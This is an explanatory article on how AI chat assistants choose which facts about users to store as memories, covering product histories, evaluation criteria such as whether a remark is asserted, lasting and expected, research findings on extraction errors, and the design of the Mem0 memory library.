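# How AI assistants decide which facts about a user to remember

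## What an assistant's memory is and who writes it

In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, memory is the ability to carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. The assistant keeps a collection of notes about each user, called the memory store. Each note, or memory entry, is usually a short sentence such as "User is vegetarian". OpenAI began testing the feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, and most of the large consumer assistants now have it in some form. The store holds only a selection of what people type. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, written for the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) describe an assistant with memory as a system designed "to read selected notes". In current products, a language model does much of the selecting, usually without asking the user first.

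Suppose a user types, "I'm in Singapore and need somewhere for dinner tonight. I'm vegetarian. My sister's coming too and she can't eat gluten." The assistant suggests a restaurant and the chat ends. How much of this should the assistant still remember next month?

The diet is fairly clearly worth remembering, because it bears on every later question about recipes, restaurants or what to cook for guests. The city is less useful to remember, because it stops being true when the user flies home. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, describes almost the same case, in which a user asks for a dinner tip in Singapore, goes home, later asks for take-out that is still open, and gets a list of all-night places in Singapore. The remark about the sister is the hardest to decide on. If she often eats with the user, a note about gluten would save some typing, but she took no part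 in the conversation, and the note would record something about her health. OpenAI's own first example of a remark about somebody else was a happy one. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company imagined a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card design with a jellyfish in a party hat.

"Keep what the user says" does not separate these cases. The user said all of it, in one message and with equal confidence.

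### The memory cycle

The choice arises because a language model retains nothing between chats. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and chatting doesn't change them. When a new chat opens, the dinner in Singapore is not in the input. For next month's recipe to be vegetarian, the product has to save some text and include it in the model's input.

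*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for how stored memories distort answers, represents the memory store for a user *u* as a set of text statements, *Mᵤ* = {*m₁*, …, *mₙ*}. When the user sends a question *q* in a new chat, the assistant builds a prompt *p* = [*Mᵤ* ∥ *q*], where ∥ means joining one text to another. The model *f* then draws its answer *y* from *f*(· | *p*), which gives the probability of each possible answer to that prompt. The model is the same for every user, so in this simplest arrangement, everything the assistant carries over about one person is plain text in *Mᵤ*.

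Text moves into and out of the memory store in five steps. In extraction, a language model reads the conversation and produces candidate memories, such as "User is vegetarian", "User is in Singapore" and "User's sister cannot eat gluten". In admission, a rule determines whether each candidate is added to the store, merged with an older entry or dropped. In storage, the system saves the resulting entries. Anthropic keeps Claude's as short files sorted by topic, while Microsoft keeps those of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. In retrieval, the system selects entries to put into the model's input when a new chat begins. The final step, use, is what the model does with those entries.

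A single setting can determine whether an assistant remembers a fact. By default, Claude keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of its memory. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude will remember once the user has switched sensitive topics on.

Extraction and admission together make up the decision to remember. They can happen at once, as when a model writes a note straight into the store during a chat. Retrieval and use can only draw on what was stored, though a poor decision often first shows at those stages, as with the take-out in Singapore. Sometimes retrieval involves no selection. In many deployed systems, according to Pulipaka and colleagues, the whole store goes into every new conversation. This makes a bad entry more harmful, because it is present whatever the user asks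 about. OpenAI describes a more selective approach in its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, in which the assistant looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response.

### Context, logs, instructions and training

People use the word "memory" for several related things. One is the context window, the text that a model can take in at one time, including the conversation so far. If the user asks, five messages into the dinner chat, whether a dish will suit both diners, the assistant can account for the sister's gluten restriction without a memory feature, because her diet is still in the context window. Rijo (2026), in *Agent memory*, defines memory as storage that lasts "beyond a context window that resets each time".

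The chat log is the full transcript, which most products keep so that users can scroll back. Memory entries come from the log but do not depend on it afterwards. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and Anthropic gives the same warning about Claude in *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans, Anthropic also offers a separate feature that lets Claude search old transcripts and pull passages into the current chat. This feature requires no decision about what to store, because the log already holds everything and Claude chooses passages when the user asks.

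Users write custom instructions themselves. These are standing directions, entered on a settings page, about the user or how the assistant should reply, so the assistant doesn't have to extract facts from conversation. Gemini has a similar feature that lets users enter facts by hand or tell the assistant to remember them in a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes "Remember that I don't own a car" among its examples. Here too, the user has already decided that the fact matters, and the software only has to save it.

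Training data is the text developers use to build or improve the model for all its users. Storing "User is vegetarian" as a memory does not retrain the model. However, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the relevant setting is on. Some products have separate settings for training and personalisation. Microsoft, for example, tells users in its privacy FAQ for consumer Copilot that they can opt out of training and keep personalisation.

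### Stated and inferred facts, precision and recall

A stated fact, such as "User is vegetarian", is something the user said about themselves, which the system keeps in the same or equivalent words. An inferred fact is something the system concluded but the user did not say. From the dinner message, a model might infer "User travels often" or "User is vegetarian for religious reasons". Either could be true, but neither is in the message.

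Real stores contain both what users have stated and what the assistant has inferred. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. The summary gave his location as Half Moon Bay, California, and noted that he had explicitly referred to the town several times. It also described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", citing conversations about pelican migration, pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios. Willison commented that he has other interests. A liking for pelican jokes is perhaps some evidence that he watches birds, but it is far weaker than a statement that he does.

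A fact can be stated and still not be worth storing. For example, "User is in Singapore" is a poor entry a week later, because the user may have left.

Precision is the share of stored entries that should have been stored. Recall is the share of facts worth storing that the system did store. Suppose the dinner chat produces three entries: "User is vegetarian", "User is in Singapore" and "User cannot eat gluten", the last of which is really about the user's sister. Only the vegetarian entry should have been stored, so precision is one in three. If the facts worth storing were the user's diet and the sister's, recall is one in two. But someone who thinks the assistant has no business recording the sister's diet would count only one fact worth storing, and recall would be perfect with the same three entries. Both measures therefore depend on a judgement about what is worth remembering. Improving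 one can also worsen the other, since a system that stores every remark misses nothing but keeps many useless entries.

### From saved memories to background synthesis

ChatGPT has the best-documented history, and who writes its memory has changed over time. OpenAI tested a feature called saved memories in February 2024, launched it in April and had extended it to free and paying users by September. Saved memories was a list of items that ChatGPT added to during conversations. At the outset, OpenAI told users that they could ask ChatGPT to add something to the list or let it "pick up details itself". Two years later, OpenAI said the same system had relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. That suggests ChatGPT saved details inconsistently when users didn't ask it to, although OpenAI was by then introducing a replacement and had reason to emphasise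 the old system's faults.

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a paying user's past chats, and free accounts got a lighter version that June. Willison first guessed that it searched old transcripts. He changed his mind after reading Johann Rehberger's investigation, which indicated that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations, updated it often, and inserted it into each new chat. To write such a summary, a model must decide what to keep before the new chat begins. Willison's summary also included things he had never said, such as the age of his account in weeks and a tally of messages with good and bad "interaction quality".

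OpenAI has since confirmed that the April 2025 change introduced the first version of "dreaming", a form of background synthesis that builds and revises a picture of the user from past chats, outside any conversation. For a year it supplemented the saved list, and OpenAI concedes that it was not good enough to replace it. A version that could work alone began rolling out on 4 June 2026, starting with paying users in the United States, as Bonifacic (2026) reported that day in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI says it cut the computing power needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the system too. Some accounts still have the option of using the saved list.

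An assistant that writes its memory list during the chat has to decide then whether to save a remark about an upcoming trip to Singapore. Background synthesis can return to the note later and change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which stays true. The assistant therefore doesn't have to discard a temporary fact to keep it from going out of date, though the past-tense version may not be useful.

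Anthropic went in the opposite direction. Claude's earlier memory was a synthesis of the user's chats that refreshed every 24 hours. In 2026 the company replaced it, for most users, with individual topics that Claude saves during the chat. In Anthropic's example, when a deadline moves, Claude already has the new date in the next conversation. Two of the leading developers have therefore tried writing memories both during and after the conversation, and they currently use different approaches.

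### Which assistants have memory, and whether it starts switched on

Memory is on by default for most personal accounts. Claude's memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and off on Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. In the consumer Copilot, Microsoft has personalisation on by default wherever it offers the feature, which excludes Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. The control is also on by default in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Administrators can switch memory off but, according to Microsoft's documentation, cannot restrict what type of information it stores.

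OpenAI's current help page explains ChatGPT's memory switches but doesn't give their default settings. Popular Science reports in a guide to the settings that memories are on by default.

Gemini could recall past chats before ChatGPT could. Citron (2025) announced the feature for Google's paid tier in February 2025, in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. That August, 9to5Google (2025) reported a new setting for learning from past chats, which was on by default, and in February 2026 9to5Google (2026) reported that it had been extended to free users everywhere except Europe. When the feature reached Britain, Google again confirmed that it was on by default, in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Users later gained a way to see and edit what Gemini remembers, which Campbell (2026) reported in November 2026 in *You can now see and edit what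 Google Gemini remembers about you*.

Meta AI began remembering details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger at the end of 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). According to Meta's help page, the assistant saves a detail when the user asks, and may also save one automatically, with a "Memory updated" notice after the message. Meta describes automatic saving there as part of the assistant's ordinary behaviour, but does not mention a default. xAI's Grok got memory in beta in April 2025, according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025).

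The sources for memory are also expanding beyond chat. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Google's equivalent, Personal Intelligence, requires the user to opt in and choose which apps to connect; after that, it is on by default in each new chat. When an assistant draws on a user's inbox, its information about the user can come from text that other people wrote.

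## What makes a remark worth keeping

The dinner message from Singapore mixed remarks that deserve different treatment. The user's location will soon be out of date, and the gluten restriction applies to someone else. Extraction prompts often combine such reasons into one instruction to keep whatever is useful or lasting, which makes it hard to tell later why an entry was a mistake. It helps to ask five separate questions. Is the note about the user? Did the user assert it? Will it stay true? Will it help later? Would the user expect the assistant to keep it?

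### Five tests

The five tests apply to each candidate memory separately, because one remark can produce several, some good and some bad. A memory can fail any one test while passing the other four.

A note is about the user if it describes the user. Suppose someone types, "Please remember that my sister can't eat gluten. She has dinner with us every Sunday." The user has asserted this and wants the assistant to remember it, it will probably stay true for years, and it will help with Sunday dinners. However, it is about the sister. The assistant can still keep the note, but the note has to name her, or the store ends up with "User cannot eat gluten".

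Asserting something means putting it forward as true. Suppose a user writes, "Keep a note of my allergies. Am I allergic to penicillin?" The note "User is allergic to penicillin" would be about the user, lasting, useful and the kind of thing they want on record, but the user only asked whether it was true and did not assert it.

A note must stay true until the assistant next uses it, which may be months later. "I'm in Singapore until Friday, so bear that in mind when I ask about food" fails this test because it will be wrong by Saturday. It passes the other four, including usefulness, since the user may well ask about food before then.

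A note is useful if it would improve a future answer. A user who says "Remember that I was born on a Tuesday" is stating a permanent fact about themselves and asking the assistant to keep it, but it is hard to think of a question that the fact would help answer.

Finally, a user expects the assistant to keep a note if they would not be surprised to find it there next month. A user might ask, "I was adopted, and my children don't know. How do I start that conversation?" The adoption is a permanent fact about the user, and remembering it would be useful if they later asked which illnesses might run in the family. But the user only wanted help talking to their children, and may be dismayed if the assistant mentions the adoption in another chat. A list of legally sensitive topics might miss this case, because European data protection law does not make adoption a special category of its own.

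Users rarely say what they expect an assistant to remember, so it usually has to infer what to keep. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had written for 65 people who donated their data. They searched the messages behind the entries for words such as "remember" and "save", and found an explicit request in only 4 per cent of cases.

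### How long a remark stays true

Personality psychologists have a scale that helps in judging how long a remark about a user will stay true. It runs from passing states, such as moods, to dispositional traits, the general tendencies that show in a person's behaviour over years. Characteristic adaptations fall in between, and *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a design for AI agents with personas, lists these as needs, values, goals and strategies. Habits also fit best in the middle, since people may keep them for years and then drop them when they change jobs.

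Dash and colleagues used the scale to describe what ChatGPT stores. Just over half of the entries recorded something psychological. Of these, 73 per cent recorded a desire, a label that covered preferences as well as goals, and 16 per cent an intention. Emotions appeared in 14 per cent and perceptions in 7 per cent, with some entries carrying more than one label. This fits OpenAI's stated policy of preferring lasting details to short-lived ones. However, the labels don't show how long a mental state lasts. "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" might describe a goal held for years or only for a day.

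"I am training for a marathon" is a goal, so it belongs in the middle of the scale. It should stay true for some months, until race day. "I sprained my ankle" reports an event, but it implies an injury that will usually heal in weeks, which puts it close to the passing end of the scale even though an injury isn't a state of mind. Both notes can be true at once, since plenty of runners are in training and injured, although OpenAI used the pair as an example of saved memories that "contradict one another" in an FAQ quoted by Thurrott (2026). But the notes expire at different times, and an assistant reading both later can't tell whether the ankle has healed or the race is over.

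*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, has a rule that a temporary restriction does not reverse a stable preference, and that the revised entry should keep the condition and its duration. By analogy, the store might hold "User is training for a marathon but stopped running in June 2026 after spraining an ankle".

Papers differ on how long a fact must stay true to be worth keeping. For facts about the outside world, Tao and colleagues ask whether the fact will still hold a week later. The marathon and the ankle would probably both pass that test if it applied to them. *PGMem* (2026) sets a much stricter condition for traits, which must be true of the user "in general", with no particular time, place or context attached. Both remarks fail this condition, though "User is a runner" might pass.

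A single message is weak evidence of a trait. In the data behind *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), 74 per cent of the variation in the psychological states that users expressed was within the same person across different contexts. If that holds for ordinary chats, a curt message reflects the user's circumstances more than their character. *Emergi-PersonaOS* draws on a theory that treats a trait as a distribution of states, which can't be estimated from one observation.

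### When has the user asserted something?

This test produces many of the awkward cases, although it should be the easiest to apply because the user's words are in the chat.

The premises of a user's question are often safe to store. Someone who asks "What should I get my husband for his birthday?" almost certainly has a husband. Tao and colleagues include a rule in their prompt that "is my shoe broken?" never yields "the shoe is broken", and they present this as a ban on storing a question's premises. But the user is asking whether the shoe is broken, and the premise is that the user has a shoe. Elsewhere in the same prompt, Tao and colleagues tell the model to remember a son whom the user mentions only in passing, so they do accept some of what users take for granted.

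In *PIA*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a consumer health assistant whose memory system follows a stricter rule. A question that merely presupposes a past event does not count as a statement that it happened. Taken literally, this rule would exclude "Why did the new tablets make me dizzy?", even though the user has all but reported the dizziness. It might work better to keep what users take for granted about their own lives and leave out what they are asking.

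Requests raise a similar difficulty. When a user in Dash and colleagues' data typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is quite likely true, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else.

When a user asks a question on behalf of a friend, the system also needs to be careful about whom the fact describes. "My friend is thirteen weeks pregnant. Which cheeses should she avoid?" supports a note about the friend, but not one about the user's health. Some people say "friend" when they mean themselves. The system can't tell, and it has good reason not to try, since a user who does this has made it fairly clear that they don't want the fact attached to them.

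Memories drawn from fiction can look like facts about the user. Another user in Dash and colleagues' data asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation "to something more interesting". ChatGPT then stored that the person's occupation had changed to creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The researchers masked the name, so we can't be sure, but the person seems to be a fictional character. A different entry recorded that the user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". Without the words "in their model", the entry would read as a claim about a real legislature. Role-play carries the same risk. If a user rehearses an argument with the assistant playing a landlord, this shows at most that the user wanted to practise.

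A user who asks "If I moved to Lisbon, would I need a visa?" hasn't said they plan to move. At most, the assistant can note that they asked about it. Similarly, it should record a guess only as a guess. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, a user suspects a battery fault and confirms it several messages later. The note from the earlier message may record only the suspicion, even though it turned out to be right, and the confirmation goes into a separate note.

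A literal reading of sarcasm can produce the opposite of what the user meant. For example, "Another 6 a.m. meeting, my favourite" becomes "User enjoys early meetings". Tao and colleagues tell the model to use context and common sense, and to record the user's real attitude if there is one. If a user says "my son is such a pig", the model may record that the user is frustrated with their son's recent behaviour, as an event rather than a lasting fact.

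Pasted and uploaded documents are harder, because the text is often about the user. In one case a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter about "my experience", and ChatGPT stored the user's name. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether entries had support, and it gave this one the lowest rating, but it couldn't see the file. If the file was the user's own CV, the entry was probably correct. If the user had uploaded a colleague's CV and asked for comments, taking the name from the file would have recorded the colleague's name as the user's. Users don't claim anything about themselves just by sharing a document, so the system has to rely on how they describe it.

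The last case is a suggestion that the assistant made and the user never took up. Suppose the assistant proposes sending all future receipts to a work address, and the user changes the subject. Saving "User wants receipts sent to their work address" would record the assistant's idea as the user's decision. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this error and several like it in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They inserted the same claim into 50 customer-service conversations in two ways, once in the user's own words and once from another source, such as the assistant or a third-party report, without the user adopting it. This gave 350 pairs. They ran seven sets of writing instructions on each of seven language models.

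When a claim did not come from the user, the systems left it out 74.0 per cent of the time, stored it with its source or uncertainty intact 8.2 per cent of the time, and stored it as though it had the user's authority 17.8 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of such claims that were stored had therefore lost their origin. These figures are averages across seven kinds of error, including the unconfirmed suggestion.

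When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and required the model to store it, the share of claims that lost their origin rose to 55.8 per cent. It fell to 9.9 per cent when they also told the model to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed it. Much, though not all, of this error therefore seems avoidable with a better-written rule.

### What written rules leave out

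Tao and colleagues give the most detailed rules of this kind. Their prompt tells a language model how to label synthetic conversations, and human annotators then review the labels. Every lasting memory must meet four conditions. It must be explicit, meaning that the user has stated or confirmed it. It must have the correct subject. It must have future value, meaning that recalling it in another session would change an answer, a decision or how the assistant carries out a task. And it must be irreplaceable, meaning that it can't easily be rebuilt from public knowledge or live tools. Tao and colleagues address durability in their definitions of each type of memory, with reminders that one action is not a habit and one plan is not a long-term goal.

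However, the four gates do not apply to memories of single events. The system can still store a remark that is too short-lived to become a lasting fact as a dated event, so the durability test mostly determines how the system files a remark.

*DimMem* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts memories into facts, episodes and profile. Facts cover what something is, what exists or what the current status is. Profile covers what someone is like in the long term, including their preferences and habits. Tao and colleagues also separate facts from profile, but they count all of the user's own attributes as profile, and their facts are about other things, such as a shop that closes on Mondays. "User is a nurse" is therefore a fact in *DimMem* but profile in Tao and colleagues' scheme.

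Qiu and colleagues count current status as a fact, so "User is in Singapore" can fall in the same category as "User was born in Leeds". They give each entry a field for the time when it holds, which helps separate temporary facts from lasting ones if the model fills it in. They also forbid turning a single event into a long-term profile. Their extraction prompts include a general ban on adding unsupported information but don't specifically address questions, sarcasm or role-play.

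*Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, has the shortest rule. A note enters the profile only when the speaker has said outright that something lasting is true of them, or has asked the assistant to remember such a fact. The paper contrasts "I usually spend forty dollars", which is worth keeping, with "Only sixty tonight", which applies to one errand, and "tell him I'll call back", which the speaker addressed to another person. The rule doesn't mention usefulness, so "I was born on a Tuesday" would also be kept.

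| Rules | About the user | Asserted | Stays true | Helps later | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Must have the right subject | Yes, in detail | Yes, but events are exempt | Yes | Omitted |
| Qiu and colleagues | Partly: mainly uses the user's messages | Partly: no unsupported additions | Partly: current status counts | Yes | Omitted |
| Yoon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and keep if in doubt | Omitted |
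| *Jarvis* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Omitted | Partly: accepts requests to remember |

Software libraries that developers use to add memory to their products vary in the same way. Zhan and colleagues adapted instructions from several of these libraries for their experiment. The LangMem instructions call for a caveat on anything uncertain, reported or hypothetical, while the Graphiti instructions call for the model to extract liberally and leave out comments about confidence. Claims lost their origin in 16.0 per cent of cases with the LangMem instructions and 24.0 per cent with the Graphiti ones. The two sets of instructions also differ in other ways, so the caveat may not explain the whole gap.

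None of these rules depends on whether the user would expect the assistant to keep the note. OpenAI's policy, as Dash and colleagues summarise it, comes closer, since it excludes overly personal details unless the user asks ChatGPT to store them. The omission is understandable, because the text a model reads often shows whether someone made a statement but may not show what they expect the assistant to keep. Tao and colleagues also worked with invented users, so they had no real users to ask.

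### Usefulness and the case for keeping everything

When a system writes a note, it can't determine whether the note will be useful, because that depends on what the user asks later. Suppose a user wants to get paint out of a jumper, and mentions the brand and shade because it is the paint from their hall. Qiu and colleagues' rule against keeping details of the current task would probably exclude the shade, and most people would agree with that. But the shade would be useful a year later if the user scuffs the wall and wants to buy the same paint. Even being born on a Tuesday could matter if the user visits Ghana and asks about their Akan name, since Akan families traditionally name children after the day of the week they were born.

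Yoon and colleagues tell the model to keep a remark when in doubt, reasoning that a redundant fact can be removed later but a missed one can't be recovered. This makes sense if the conversation disappears afterwards, but most products keep the chat log, so a later search could still find the missed fact. Their reasoning also doesn't cover false or unwelcome notes, which can do more harm than redundant ones.

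Another response is to avoid choosing at all. The system stores the whole conversation and selects passages when a question arrives. *Mnemon* (2026) argues that no processing at the time of writing can improve on raw records in the information they hold. In standard notation, let *H* be the conversation history, *M* the notes that a system makes from it before seeing the question *Q*, and *A* the correct answer. Then

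*I*(*A*; *M* | *Q*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *H* | *Q*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another once the question is known. The notes can't reveal more about the answer than the history does, and they will often reveal less.

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared two versions of a question-answering system that differed only in what they stored. One stored short verbatim chunks of conversation, and the other stored notes that a language model had extracted. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people, the system answered 43.9 per cent of questions correctly with the chunks and 28.0 per cent with the notes. On LongMemEval-S, which has longer histories, the scores were 67.4 and 45.4 per cent. The gap remained in several checks, including one with a stronger extraction model.

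Some information is lost when a system rewords what the user said. An gives the example of a programmer who asks the assistant to "use type hints everywhere". Type hints are labels in code that show what kind of data to expect. A summary reduces this request to a preference for type hints and loses "everywhere". On a test of such instructions, memory based on summaries gave 14 per cent exact matches, compared with 91 per cent when the system retrieved the original words. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) similarly concludes that retrieval alone struggles to recover what a system discarded or distorted when it first stored the conversation.

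Some of An's results also favour extraction. With chunks, the system was worse at recognising when the history contained no answer, which could lead an assistant to invent a memory. Chunks also cost 65 per cent more per question, although the cost per thousand correct answers was close, at $12.50 against $11.90 for the extracted notes. Extraction did much better on a synthetic test in which An planted facts that matched the extractor's categories and the questions combined several of them. It passed 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for chunks. A user's diet or home city may be more like those planted facts than the loose detail of a long conversation.

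These benchmarks also differ from everyday use in that their questions about the past usually point to the passage that answers them. When a user asks for dinner ideas without mentioning their diet, a search for passages about dinner could miss "I'm vegetarian" if they said it while shopping for shoes. A short list of standing facts included in every chat avoids this problem.

Even if an assistant stored every word a user said, its record of their life would be incomplete and unbalanced. In a pilot by Yoon and colleagues, eight of the nine recorded nights of sleep were bad, which they attribute to people mentioning sleep when it goes wrong. The users were synthetic, so the figure illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

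*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* acknowledges that keeping raw histories raises privacy concerns, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A system that stores everything doesn't judge whether the user would expect a remark to be remembered, so it keeps the remark about adoption with the rest. If a product already keeps the chat log, no new text is stored, but the user may think of the log as an archive to scroll through and be unprepared for the assistant to bring it up.

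Waiting to judge a remark helps with some of the tests. By next month, it may be clear that the user has left Singapore or that the shade of paint mattered. But waiting doesn't make it clearer who said something or whether they meant it. For that, the system needs the original words, including any question mark or "if". *REMORA* (2026), a voice-first memory assistant, stores a short summary along with the original words. It uses the summary to search and answer, and shows the user the verbatim passage when they ask where a memory came from.

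Storing a supporting quotation with each note preserves the wording of the remarks the system selected, but it can't recover the remarks the system passed over. Each of An's extracted notes included such a quotation, and the notes still did worse than the transcript chunks. Chunks and notes stored together scored 42.5 per cent on LoCoMo, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score for chunks alone. An concludes that extracted notes should supplement the transcript rather than replace it.

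## How language models choose what to store

Written rules like those of Tao and colleagues guide a language model, but the model must still apply them to each remark. Some systems score each candidate memory, or check it against the conversation, before storing it. Others rely on the model's judgement. The model can choose what to store during the chat, in a separate step after each exchange, or later, when it reviews many chats together. The timing matters a lot for a remark like "I'm in Singapore and need somewhere for dinner tonight", which is soon out of date.

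### Writing a note during the chat

ChatGPT saves memories with a tool called "bio". A tool is a function that the model uses by sending it a message, as ChatGPT does to search the web or make an image. When the model decides to remember something, it sends bio a plain-text note, which immediately becomes a memory entry without a separate step to approve it.

OpenAI's instructions for the tool were very short at first. In the prompt that Willison got ChatGPT to print in February 2024, OpenAI told the model to write "whatever information you want to remember" and gave no criteria for choosing. A much fuller version, dated 27 September 2025, appears in a transcript that Zei33 (2026) posted as *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt B*. OpenAI did not publish this text, so the wording may not be exact, but the transcript closely matches the storage policy that Dash and colleagues summarise from OpenAI's documentation.

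According to the transcript, the model should write to the bio tool when the user asks it to save or forget something, or shares information that will be useful in future conversations and "valid for a long time". It should leave out trivial facts, short-lived facts, facts it already has, and personal details that "could feel creepy". It should also never store information on subjects such as health, religion, political affiliation, criminal records and precise location. An explicit request from the user overrides all of these exclusions, and the model must then use the tool.

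The transcript also specifies how notes are written. Most notes begin with "User" or the user's name, as in "User's hobbies are basketball and weightlifting, not running or puzzles." To remove a stored fact, the model writes a note such as "Forget that the user is shopping for an oven."

These instructions cover whether a note will stay true and whether it will help later, and the word "creepy" at least touches on what the user would expect. They don't cover whether the user asserted the fact, or whether it is about the user at all. ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for similar bands. That note breaks none of the instructions and records the kind of lasting, harmless preference that they encourage the model to save.

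Under the 2025 instructions, the model should not save the dinner remark from Singapore, because the user's location is a short-lived fact. But the instructions make an exception for explicit requests, so if the user types, "Remember that I'm in Singapore this week," the model has to save it. The model isn't instructed to include an end date, and the entry stays the same after the week is over unless the user or the model returns to the subject. This exception lets in some of the entries most likely to go out of date.

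Users can download their ChatGPT history, which records each use of the bio tool and so makes the model's choices unusually easy to study. Dash and colleagues searched for the confirmation that bio returns after an update, then traced each one back to the model's note and the user's message before it. The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 exchanges, or about eleven per entry. The researchers counted only conversations with at least one entry, so the rate across all chats must be lower. Fifteen of their 80 participants had no entries.

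The same researchers found that few of these entries followed a request to remember. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report much the same for users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where the model wrote over 95 per cent of entries without a command. Both teams identified requests using lists of words such as "remember" and "store", which could miss requests in unusual wording. Still, the figures contradict The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, which says the original feature saved only what users told it to save. They are easier to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the old system relied on strong cues, because a statement such as "I'm vegetarian" is a strong cue even though it isn't a request.

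When a model writes notes during the chat, it has the conversation in front of it, which helps it tell a joke from a complaint. It can also see the existing entries, which helps it avoid repeating them, and the new note is ready for the next chat. However, the model has to choose what to store while it is also answering the user, and before the conversation is over. If it notes a planned trip and the user later says the trip is cancelled, the model must notice that the note is now wrong and write another. It also doesn't go back to check for remarks it missed.

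### Extracting facts in a separate step

Developers who build their own assistants can use a separate program to choose what to store. One is Mem0 (pronounced "mem-zero"), a software library from a company of the same name. The paper *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's original design, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made all the decisions.

The process begins when a new pair of messages arrives, usually one from the user and the assistant's reply. The system builds a prompt

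*P* = (*S*, *R*, *m*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ),

where *m*ₜ₋₁ and *m*ₜ are the new messages, *R* is a set of recent messages and *S* is a summary of the whole conversation, which a separate process refreshes from time to time. Chhikara and colleagues set the window of recent messages to ten. From this prompt, the model produces a set of candidate memories Ω = {ω₁, …, ωₙ}. The candidates should come only from the new pair. The summary and the recent messages are there to help the model interpret it, for example by making clear that "there" means Singapore.

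The system then takes the candidates one at a time. For each, it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, to find the ten stored entries closest in meaning. The model reads the candidate alongside those entries and chooses one of four operations.

| Operation | When the model should choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No entry has the same meaning | "User is in Singapore" goes into a store with nothing about the trip |
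| Update | The candidate adds detail to an entry | "User is in Singapore" becomes "User is in Singapore for work" |
| Delete | The candidate contradicts an entry | "User is back in Cardiff" removes "User is in Singapore" |
| Do nothing | The store needs no change | The user mentions again that they are in Singapore |

This design can remove an outdated entry when the user says something that contradicts it, without the user having to ask. But the model may find a contradiction where there is none. Suppose the store contains "User lives in Cardiff" and the new fact is "User is in Singapore". The two are close in meaning because both concern the user's location, so the model is likely to receive them together. It should add the new entry and keep the old one. If the user is only away for a week and the model deletes the old entry, the assistant loses its record of where the user lives. Chhikara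 and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as a network of people, places and the relationships between them. It marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them, which makes such a mistake easier to undo.

A more basic limitation is that the four operations compare a candidate with what is already in the store, and none checks the conversation to see whether the candidate is true. "Do nothing" is meant for candidates that require no change, which in practice are usually repetitions. If the extraction step turns the remark about the sister into "User cannot eat gluten", and the store has no entry about gluten, the false note fits the definition of "add". The extraction step is therefore the only real barrier to false or unwelcome entries.

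Chhikara and colleagues' test was unlikely to expose this. They ran Mem0 on LoCoMo, which has ten conversations with about 200 questions each. The original set includes questions that the conversation does not answer, to test whether a system identifies them as unanswerable. Chhikara and colleagues left these out because there were no reference answers to mark against. But a false entry would do the most visible damage on these questions, by supplying an answer where there should be none.

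### Adding without deleting

In April 2026 Mem0 replaced this procedure with a simpler one. According to the library's official description, a single model call now extracts facts and adds them to the store, and there is no update or delete operation: "Memories accumulate; nothing is overwritten." Mem0 says on its website that it made the change because the new procedure keeps the history intact and makes extraction about twice as fast.

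Under the new design, "User is in Singapore" and "User is back in Cardiff" both stay in the store. When a question concerns the present, the retrieval step is meant to rank the entry with the right date highest. It also ranks memories the assistant has used recently slightly higher and idle ones lower, but never hides or deletes them.

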